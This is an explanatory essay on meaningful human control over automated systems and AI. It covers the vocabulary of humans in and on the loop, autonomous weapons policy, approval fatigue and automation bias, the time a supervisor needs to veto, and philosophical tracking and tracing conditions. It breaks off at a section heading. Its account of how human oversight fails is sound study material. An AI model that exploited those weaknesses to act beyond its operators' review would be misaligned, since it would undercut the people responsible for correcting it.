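# How system architecture and intended purpose shape meaningful human control over AI

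## In the loop, on the loop, and what meaningful human control means

Meaningful human control over an automated system is enough control to guide what the system does and to justify holding people responsible for it. A person who is merely present while a machine works, or who presses a button whenever it prompts, does not have this control. The phrase comes from a debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Writers on self-driving cars, surgical robots and artificial intelligence in general have since adopted it, mostly to argue that people must keep such control. They agree much less on what it requires of an actual machine and its operator. Part of this disagreement comes from using terms loosely.

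### What the operator can do

People usually classify automated systems by the power a human operator has while the system runs. The two basic powers are approval, where the system acts only after the operator says yes, and veto, where it acts unless the operator says no. If the operator is distracted or asleep, a system that needs approval waits, while one subject only to a veto carries on.

A system has a human in the loop if it needs a person's approval before it takes a given kind of action. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. The human is out of the loop if nobody approves or watches the system's actions after someone activates it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons this way, and Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations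 for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use nearly the same scheme for aircraft and spacecraft. Hobbs and Li base the choice largely on how fast decisions must be made. They think approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person has time to evaluate the machine's recommendation. Supervision makes more sense where human decisions may come too slowly, and leaving the human out may be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

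A person is on the loop only if they can stop the machine as well as watch it, and outsiders often cannot tell whether an operator has that power. Germany's Mantis, a gun that protects military bases against incoming projectiles, has an operator who "only has to monitor" it, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. The American C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, is even harder to classify. A US Army publication described an operator who certifies each target, which sounds like approval. Peter Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, described the same operator as really having only a veto, with half a second to use it. Because of cases like these, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop.

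The Pentagon uses different categories. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared the two sets of terms and found that the Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" corresponds to a weapon with a human on the loop, while its "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Two people who both oppose, or both accept, "autonomous weapons" can therefore have different weapons in mind.

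Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have older names for the same two powers. Under management by consent, the automation pursues goals the operator has set but needs consent before each new phase or critical step. The Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything unless the operator objects. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception back to business management. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should read only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked whatever was unusually good or bad. Engineers applied this advice to machines in the 1970s and gave the assistant's job to a computer.

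Dekker and Woods also reproduce a ten-level scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level six, it gives the supervisor a limited time to veto and then acts. At level seven, it acts first and reports afterwards. At level eight, it reports only when asked, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the supervisor. The three loop labels look coarse by comparison. For example, someone who learns of each action just after it happens may still be able to prevent the next one, and it is not obvious whether to call that person on the loop or out of it.

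### Which loop?

Every definition above refers to "a given kind of action", and the labels mean very little until someone specifies which kind. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for teams building AI tools in the UK Ministry of Defence, illustrates this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is therefore in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance.

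Sensor-fused artillery shells divide the work between person and machine in a more troubling way. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes how a commander positions a search area shortly before launch, and the shell's sensors then scan that area for an object that fits a programmed profile, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. The shell strikes the first object that fits, which could be a tractor or a school bus. The commander is in the loop when planning the mission but not when the shell selects its target.

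The ambiguity arises even without intelligent machines. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a squad that enters a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has written the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier decides when to fire, perhaps in a fraction of a second. Horowitz and Scharre consider all these decisions significant, and the word "control" does not specify which one counts.

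Some machines can also switch between architectures, so "in the loop" describes a setting that somebody can change. South Korea's army tested a sentry robot, the SGR-1, along the border with North Korea in 2010. The robot could not fire without a human command when Human Rights Watch wrote about it, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

The remedy is to name the decision each time, as in "in the loop of target selection" or "on the loop of braking". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) requires any discussion of automation to define which tasks the machine performs and to what extent. In 2014, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asked for the same precision with the phrase "meaningful human control", which people were already using without saying what was to be controlled. Control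 over weapon systems, over their critical functions and over individual attacks are three different demands.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons cause, coined the term "meaningful human control" and called for such control over individual attacks. In April 2013 it was responding to a UK defence minister's promise to parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that pledge with the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine, which described firing based on sensors alone as only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft, and as entirely legal if the controlling system properly applied the laws of war. Article 36 argued that the doctrine called the pledge into question and left British policy confused. It added that a human would set some parameters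 of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that this alone is clearly not enough control. It therefore asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over each attack and to spell out what that involves. It wanted operators to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person to start each attack by a positive action, and the people responsible to be accountable for the outcome.

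"Attack" is a term from the law of war. An attack may include several targets, so Article 36 was asking for human approval of each attack, not necessarily of every shot. Article 36 (2016) later explained that commanders must make certain legal judgements about each attack, and that they no longer make them if a machine moves from one attack to the next without fresh human judgement. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic also called for control over individual attacks, not only over whole operations.

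Article 36 bases its demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Together, the premises imply that there must be human control and that it must meet a certain standard, which is what "meaningful" refers to. The person pressing the button is still in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without them. The loop labels therefore describe what power an operator has, but not whether the operator is in a position to use it well.

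One reason people find these arrangements worrying is the responsibility gap, in which an automated system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Human Rights Watch considered who could be held responsible for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon. It thought it difficult and arguably unfair to blame the commander who deployed the weapon, the programmer or the manufacturer, and pointless to punish the robot. Horowitz and Scharre, who call this an "accountability gap", cite an example from 2003, early in the Iraq war, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

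Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. It affects both approval and veto. Singer's point about the C-RAM operator was partly about the half second, but also about how few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Because of this bias, a person with real power to overrule a machine may hardly ever use it.

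The US government prefers a slightly older phrase to "meaningful human control". Since 2012 its policy on weapons has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current directive on autonomy in weapons, repeats the wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition of human judgement but complained that the department had missed a chance to resolve the ambiguity. Article 36 objects that "appropriate" is too dependent on context, though it concedes that any adjective would be vague until states spell out the elements of control behind it. Horowitz and Scharre similarly warn that, without a definition, "meaningful" risks becoming a pleasant-sounding catchphrase.

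Replacing "control" with "judgement" seems more important than replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", because a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, and have no power to approve or veto anything afterwards. The word "levels" also implies that the right amount of judgement varies. The Pentagon has not committed to keeping a human in the loop for its weapons generally. The exception, in its 2022 nuclear policy, is for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The directive's wording may change. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the White House has told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

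### Two senses of purpose

Someone who argues that control should depend on "purpose" could mean the intended purpose of the system or the purpose of control, and people in this debate often confuse the two. The intended purpose of a system is the use its makers design and supply it for, including the tasks, people and settings they have in mind. The purpose of control is the reason for wanting a human involved, such as safety, responsibility or dignity.

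Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, require that users understand the outcome they are seeking with a technology, which is close to the idea of intended purpose. Horowitz and Scharre collect three reasons for human control from other writers: somebody should be legally accountable when a weapon strikes the wrong target, humans should remain morally responsible for killing, and weapons should not get out of control when they malfunction. They also find that some writers see human control as a means of making sure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war, while others hold that a weapon that complied perfectly would still be unacceptable without human control.

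A system's intended purpose is distinct from the purpose of having a human involved. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has one intended purpose, but people may want a human involved for several reasons, and these favor different designs. A fast and reliable cut-off helps a great deal if the worry is that the gun will fire on a friendly aircraft. If people worry instead that nobody will answer for a mistake, it may matter more that an identifiable officer, who knew how the gun behaves, decided to switch it on.

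### Three cases

The US Navy first installed the Phalanx gun on a ship in 1980. Human Rights Watch says it senses an approaching missile or aircraft and fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at it. According to the Navy, the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets on its own, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. At least 30 countries own similar supervised defensive systems, according to Horowitz and Scharre. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them, and watching, ready to switch them off, rather than by pushing a button for each target.

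A second case is a car that drives itself in some conditions but may hand control back. While the car drives, the person in the driver's seat has at most a veto and may not be watching the road. When the car meets something it cannot handle, that person has to take over, perhaps at short notice. A single journey can involve several architectures.

The third case is software that screens job applicants by scoring or ranking their applications, after which a recruiter decides whom to interview. The recruiter does not have to act within half a second and formally approves every invitation. But a recruiter who reads only the top of the list never looks at the applications at the bottom, so the software's ranking alone determines that those applicants are not interviewed.

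The loop labels roughly fit all three systems, but it is unclear whether they identify what matters in any of them. Perhaps the operator's power to approve or veto is what matters. Or perhaps the form of control should depend on the system's purpose and where it runs, or on why a human is wanted there in the first place. Some philosophers instead ask whether the system's behaviour responds to human moral reasons ("tracking") and can be traced to a person who understands it ("tracing").

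## The view that the operator's place in the loop sets the form of control

Approving a machine's actions and supervising a machine that acts by itself are different jobs. People fail at them in different ways, so they need different things to do them well. If this is right, designers cannot work out what meaningful control of a system requires until they know which job its operator has.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue for this view in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They compare the approver to a gate, because the process cannot continue without the approver, and the supervisor to a switch, which can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. On Sheridan's ten-level scale, the move from approval to veto is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux think it gives the person a different kind of role.

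Proponents of this view distinguish approvers from supervisors by what happens if the person does nothing. An approver's signature is required before the output can proceed, even if they sign routinely. A supervisor who rightly lets an output proceed doesn't change it, but is still overseeing the machine, because they would have stopped a bad output. Supervisors are harder to assess than approvers because an approver leaves a record of every decision, whereas a month without interventions doesn't show whether a supervisor was paying attention.

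*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how both approving and supervising go wrong with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Users who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". They are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Supervisors often have too little to do, so they lose track of what the system is doing and their skills fade from lack of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most. Only experiments can settle how common each failure is, but the failures are different enough that approvers and supervisors have different needs.

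### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time for each decision, which limits how many decisions the system can ask for:

requests per hour × minutes per review ≤ staff minutes available per hour

Suppose a company's software recommends whether to interview each job applicant, and a recruiter must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. In this invented example, the software makes 30 recommendations an hour and a proper review takes 4 minutes, so the reviews need 120 minutes of staff time every hour. Three recruiters can each spare 45 minutes an hour, or 135 minutes in total. This is slightly more than the reviews need, but a queue will still form if applications arrive in bursts.

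Then the company advertises more widely, and the software makes 300 recommendations an hour. Each hour's recommendations now take 1,200 minutes to review, which would require 27 recruiters. With its current three, the company can either let about 266 recommendations pile up every hour or cut each review to 27 seconds. If it shortens the reviews, a recruiter still approves every recommendation, so the architecture looks the same, but nobody has time to read the applications.

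Besides time, an approver needs evidence that does not come from the recommendation. A recruiter who can see only the software's score gains little from having more time. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the approver could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who receives a computer's estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending can also draw on the facts of the case and on legal reasoning. But a surgeon who sees a tumour's boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay has no separate view to compare it with.

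Finally, the approver must be free to refuse, which depends partly on authority and partly on how much trouble a refusal causes. If a recruiter has to justify each disagreement in writing but can agree with one click, agreeing is the easiest way to get through a long queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason in both cases. It also recommends having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, keeping their workload low enough for them to deliberate, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. A tired approver's mistakes are mostly among the agreements, although most organisations would think to audit the disagreements first.

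### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor does not have to deal with every action, but has to deal with the bad ones before they do their damage:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h starts to drift towards a barrier and will hit it in 6 seconds. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice, 1.5 seconds to understand that the car will not correct itself, half a second to decide to take over and 1 second to steer away. The veto works because these steps take 4.5 seconds in total. At 100 km/h the car covers the same distance in 3 seconds and hits the barrier just as the driver understands that it will not correct itself. The veto also fails at 50 km/h if the driver is reading a message and takes 4 seconds to notice the drift.

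The designer could keep the veto workable by limiting the car to about 66 km/h, which leaves slightly more than 4.5 seconds. Requiring the driver to approve each correction instead would not help, because a car that makes one steering correction a second would need 3,600 approvals an hour. Even at one second each, these would take up all of the driver's time.

It would be unwise to rely on a total time that only just fits within the time available. During a fire at a nuclear power plant, operators may have to work equipment by hand to shut the reactor down safely. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2007 guidance on such fires, an action is feasible if a crew can demonstrate it within the time available. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions, with enough time left to recover from an initial mistake. Drills also leave out smoke, radiation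 and noise, so a crew may be slower in a real fire.

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive includes a version of the veto condition. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. The definition allows for some damage, and a fast-firing gun may do harm before anyone can stop it. To work out how long the supervisor has to intervene, someone must therefore first decide how much harm is unacceptable.

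Detection is often the hardest part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a monitor needs a signal that separates a bad action from one that is merely unusual. If the hiring software suddenly rejects twice as many people, it may have developed a fault, or the applicants may be weaker this week. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations that make different demands on the supervisor. In a handover, the person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence, and needs to know enough about the situation to do so safely. In error detection, the person has to notice that the system is performing inadequately and decide whether to override it. The drifting car is a case of error detection, and a driver who would respond well to a warning chime may still miss the drift.

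Gaube and colleagues also insist that a supervisor needs to understand when action is necessary and have the means to take it. Without the means, the supervisor is responsible but cannot prevent harm, and the organisation has only an illusion of control.

Even a working stop control is not enough if stopping is dangerous. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a ship's gun that stops firing during an attack leaves the ship exposed. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) found that some US states allowed cars to drive with nobody inside if they could reach a "minimal risk condition", particularly after a malfunction. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the rules for autonomous weapons call for human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms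 for manual control, and adequate monitoring data.

### When speed or volume rules out an architecture

Volume is mainly a problem for approval, because every extra action takes up some of the approver's time. Speed is mainly a problem for a veto, but it can also rule out approval if waiting is dangerous. While a ship's gun waits for approval, it will not shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it also leaves the ship exposed to an incoming missile.

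The US Department of Defense seems to accept this reasoning. Its directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they target objects, not people. A time-critical attack leaves too little time to ask the operator for approval, and a saturation attack produces too many requests. The exemption may change because the White House has ordered an update to the directive. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how it would limit the risks if a new version curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgement.

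Nuclear engineers faced a similar choice much earlier. Plants in the 1970s relied on operators to respond to certain faults by hand. NRC's *Item B-17* describes an effort, dating from 1978, to set a time criterion for these actions and to determine whether operators could act in time or automatic equipment had to take over.

If both conditions fail, the remaining options are to slow the system down, reduce what it does, or control it in advance. Baum and Laux use emergency braking as an example. The car brakes too quickly for anyone to correct it, but a person may be able to adjust how sensitive the brakes are and revise the setting later. They count this as a form of being on the loop, although nobody approves or watches the braking itself. Others would not accept this for weapons. Peter Asaro, for example, demands a human decision close in time to the attack.

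Engineers have sometimes given the machine a veto over the operator. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. To avoid interfering with the mission, the system acts only after a human pilot would have reacted. Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots since 2014.

AI agents make both conditions harder to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it impossible to approve each action of an agent that plans, acts and remembers across a long task. That seems too strong, since many agents stop and ask their users for permission. But an agent that asks about everything causes the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. They also doubt that people can keep up by watching, because agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. A designer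 could require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or deletions, and rely on a veto for the rest. This reduces the number of requests, but it only works if someone can identify the hard-to-undo actions in advance.

### Direct control and control by design

Firlej and Taeihagh reached a broader classification by asking what US officials meant by human control in practice. They compared the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons with federal guidance and state laws on driverless cars, using documents from 2012 to 2018. They divided control into direct control, which a person exercises while the system runs, and indirect control, which comes from how engineers design and test it. Their "in the loop" category is narrower than a requirement for approval because it means constant physical control, as when a person drives an ordinary car.

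| Type of control | Who acts | Who can intervene | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: in the loop | Human | Human | A qualified operator who is actively present; a system that completes tasks in the time the operator intends |
| Direct: on the loop | System | Human | A qualified operator who is present; a manual override that works at any time |
| Direct: remote | System or human | Human | A qualified remote operator; a two-way link; monitoring information |
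| Indirect: by design | System | System or human | Testing and verification; compliance with the law; malfunction alerts; a data recorder |
| Indirect: by "ethical code" | System | System | The requirements for control by design, plus ethical guidelines for developers |

The requirements change from row to row, as the architectural view predicts. For example, a two-way link is essential for a remote operator but irrelevant to a driver in the front seat. Firlej and Taeihagh likewise want technical standards for direct control to cover operators, overrides and communications, and those for indirect control to cover measuring, testing and certifying the machine.

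Governments often combine the types. California let companies run cars with nobody inside if a remote operator could take over, so the companies also had to build in the communication link. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required good design as well as a human override, but officials could waive the override for "urgent military operational need". In transport, Firlej and Taeihagh found that regulators saw the human driver mostly as a temporary backup and expected to rely on design later. The state laws have probably changed since 2018, but the classification does not depend on them.

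Firlej and Taeihagh also noted that the rules gave little guidance on using an override. Illinois and Connecticut required a driver to sit ready to take control but didn't specify under what conditions the driver had to do so. Firlej and Taeihagh describe an imaginary "Weapon B", whose operator can overrule its choice of target but has very little time, and ask whether a human controls it. Under the veto condition, the answer depends on whether the operator has enough time to overrule the weapon. If the operator needs four seconds and has only two, the veto is not effective.

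### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An AI system's errors cause harm differently when a person decides whether to act on its output. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare weapons that select and attack targets by themselves with software that helps people choose targets. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

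On this view, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems need different safeguards. For an autonomous weapon, these include limits on target types, area and duration that commanders and designers set beforehand, and a way for an operator to intervene during the attack. The user has to judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful, and that judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. For decision support, the most important safeguard is that users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

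Decision-support software is at least as concerning as an autonomous weapon in some respects, even though a person decides whether to act on its output. An autonomous weapon operates only while a mission is being carried out, but decision-support software can also help draw up the list of targets beforehand and assess the results of an attack afterward. It can therefore influence which targets the person considers, and someone who approves a target from the list may never learn what the software left out.

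Blanchard and Bruun warn against treating the two categories as fixed. The Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Decision support can also become close to an autonomous weapon without anyone changing the mode. If the software recommends targets very quickly and the operator trusts it too much, the operator passively approves whatever it suggests. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that Habsora, a system Israel has used in Gaza, leaves formal authorisation of strikes to a person but works in rapid cycles, with little friction between a recommendation and an attack. In terms of the approval condition, there are more requests than the person has time to review.

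### Approval as a formality

Cases like these underlie the main objection to the architectural view, which is that an operator's formal position reveals very little about the quality of control. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. Firlej and Taeihagh report that a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons took much the same view of operators who approve recommended strikes by reflex.

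Policy, more than engineering, can also determine the operator's formal place in the loop. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. An article in War on the Rocks argues for dropping the language of loops because it falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. It would instead emphasise the judgement of the people who authorise force before they deploy a weapon.

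Baum and Laux accept most of the objection. They think a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than an approver who signs everything, and they do not count approval as oversight, because the approver is part of the process that needs overseeing. They apply this to European law, where a data protection rule restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company might appear to satisfy that rule by adding a person who signs, but the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which a signature does not provide. On their account, effective oversight usually requires the right position in the loop, but that position is not enough without the capacity, information and authority to use it.

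Proponents can reply that the operator's position still determines which improvements will help. If 300 recommendations an hour overwhelm three recruiters, the company can hire more recruiters. Adding a second supervisor to the car travelling at 100 km/h would do almost nothing, because two people still cannot react in 3 seconds. A better emergency stop might save the driver but would be useless to the recruiters. An inspector who knew only that control was poor in both cases would not know which improvement to ask for.

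I find this reply convincing, but it supports a more modest claim than that architecture decides everything.

A supervisor needs independent judgement as much as an approver does, and can lose it gradually. Baum and Laux describe a hospital clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has learned to judge danger by the system's criteria. The clinician can still override an alert, but is less likely to notice the kind of patient the system misses.

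One person may do both jobs at once. A driver might have to confirm each lane change while supervising a car that chooses its own route, so the requirements apply to each decision rather than to the vehicle as a whole. Baum and Laux worry that people who help run a process are badly placed to criticise it, and suggest that somebody else should review the overall pattern of decisions.

Neither condition specifies how good a review has to be. The company can calculate that its recruiters have four minutes for each applicant, but the calculation doesn't show whether four minutes is enough, or which facts about an applicant should change a recruiter's mind.

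## The view that responsiveness to human reasons matters more than the loop

Some philosophers think that what could change a recruiter's decision matters more than the recruiter's place in the loop. They hold that people control a system if its behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons. Having someone approve or watch the system's actions may or may not help achieve this.

The best-known version comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from ways a person in the loop can lack control. An operator may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, like a recruiter who sees only the top of a ranked list. An operator whose action makes a large difference may still misunderstand what the machine can do, or be unable to respond well in the circumstances. A government that simply declares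 an operator responsible may also find the charge unfair and hard to enforce in court, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

This worry resurfaced in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic declined to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) objects that this limit seems to treat a human who authorises the strike as the central safeguard. It doubts that people who authorise strikes using AI targeting software, as in Gaza and Ukraine, always exercise meaningful judgement.

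### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from the debate about free will. Incompatibilists think that nobody can be responsible for an action that ordinary causes fully explain, while compatibilists think that people can be if the action came about in the right way. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causes, handing a decision to a machine might automatically end human responsibility for it. But if responsibility depends on how the decision came about, people can still be responsible when a machine is part of the process.

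In 1998, the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out two conditions for what they called "guidance control". One is that the process behind an action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it recognises strong reasons to act or hold back and produces the right action in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street, accept that they ought to help, and still be unable to go outside. Their behaviour comes from their own mind, but even a very strong reason would not change it.

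The process must also be the agent's own. The agent must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame them for it. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knowingly chose a random method. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the process is not their own.

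Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on the process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include the machine, the people around it and the institutions they work in, and adapt both conditions to this larger system.

### Tracking

They borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make responsiveness more precise. Suppose you switch on the television, see Federer win a match point against Nadal, and conclude that he has won Wimbledon. But rain has delayed the match, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's match too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know he had won, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

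For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a military system that has to detect whether there are children at a target:

If there were no children at the target, the system would not report children.

If there were children at the target, the system would report children.

A single correct report does not show that either condition is met. A faulty sensor that always reports "no children" meets the first condition, because it is right about every target without children. It fails the second, which protects children, because it gives the same report when they are present. The system can make some errors, and probabilistic software can qualify, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

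A system can even get every answer right while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to detect snow. On a test of 50 wolves in snow and 50 huskies on grass, it would get all 100 right, but it would get all 100 wrong if the backgrounds were swapped. The first test therefore cannot show whether a system recognises wolves or snow.

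Tracking requires a system's behaviour to vary with both the relevant facts and the moral reasons those facts give people. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, a weapon that detects the children and attacks anyway does not track the commander's reason. People must also be able to demonstrate and verify that the system meets this requirement. The full condition applies however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the result.

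The reasons may be those of the operator, a designer, a legislator or any other human along the chain. A car that will not exceed the speed limit may be tracking a legislator's reasons but not its driver's.

### Tracing

Tracing is the counterpart of Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the agent's own. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

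When a machine is involved, responsibility can usually be traced to several people. In split-second emergencies, airline pilots defer by default to collision avoidance systems, which steer the aircraft away from others nearby. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the equipment would let them do their duty, but didn't, may be responsible for a later collision that they could no longer prevent. But pilots also have to rely on engineers and inspectors, who may be responsible if they did their jobs badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must make such checks reasonably easy for users.

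A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands, or is in a position to understand, (1) what the system can do and what effects it may have, and (2) that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both parts. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Between them they have all the necessary understanding, and nobody intends any misuse, but there is a responsibility gap because no individual meets both parts.

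Training the commanders could close the gap, but they would have a lot to learn. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous drone, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and how well trained the staff are. A rule that requires commanders to consider all this does not ensure that they can. Tracing is also meant to help prevent accidents, as well as identify someone to blame afterwards, because a person who understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it has both the ability and the motive to prevent them.

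### Control with and without an approver

On this account, a system with a human approver can fail both conditions. Suppose that hiring software has learned to favour applicants who live near the office, because most past employees did. A recruiter approves every recommendation and believes that the score measures skill. The software fails the tracking condition because its ranking would not change if a distant applicant were far better at the job. If the vendor knows about the fault but regards hiring decisions as the recruiter's responsibility, the system also fails the tracing condition.

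Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, discuss NarxCare, a real system with a human approver. It gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of misusing opioids, and the doctor decides whether to prescribe. The score's inputs are not fully public, but they reportedly include criminal records, past sexual assault and how far patients travel for care, though people in rural areas travel further for ordinary reasons. In one study, 20% of the patients the software flagged for apparently shopping around for drugs had cancer. One hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of a high score, which turned out to count medication for her pet.

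Doctors formally make the final decision, but a doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score risks legal liability and even losing their licence. This pressure makes the doctor's decision less responsive to what the patient says. Under the architectural view, one remedy would be more time for each decision. That might help a doctor notice the pet's medication, but it would not remove the legal risk.

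A system without an approver can, in principle, meet both conditions. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it runs only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter. Nobody approves its steering, but planners have kept it out of situations where it would fail to respond to an important reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are much more cautious about weapons. They thought that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings. They left open that future weapons might remain under such control in the right kind of operation, so they did not accept Peter Asaro's demand for a human decision close in time to every attack.

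### What the system is for

A system's intended purpose affects what tracking requires of it, because somebody has to decide which reasons count, whose they are, and how reliably the system must respond to them. A self-driving car should obey all the rules of the road and some unwritten conventions between road users, but not one driver's eccentric interpretation of them. It doesn't have to respond to the laws of armed conflict. A robot that looks after patients should be more responsive to signs of distress than one that serves customers in a shop, even if both can detect them equally well.

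Whether a system meets the tracking condition also depends on its setting. The car in the separate lane would no longer meet the condition if its owner took it onto a street full of cyclists, even if its software and loop stayed the same. Designers can therefore improve control by keeping cyclists out of the car's way, as well as by improving how the car responds to them.

The account is flexible, but two people can accept both conditions and still disagree about whether a system meets them. If one thinks a hiring system should respond only to ability and the other thinks it should also respond to hardship, they will judge the same software differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and regard the choice of relevant reasons as a moral question that a definition of control cannot settle.

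### Ordering reasons by their distance from the action

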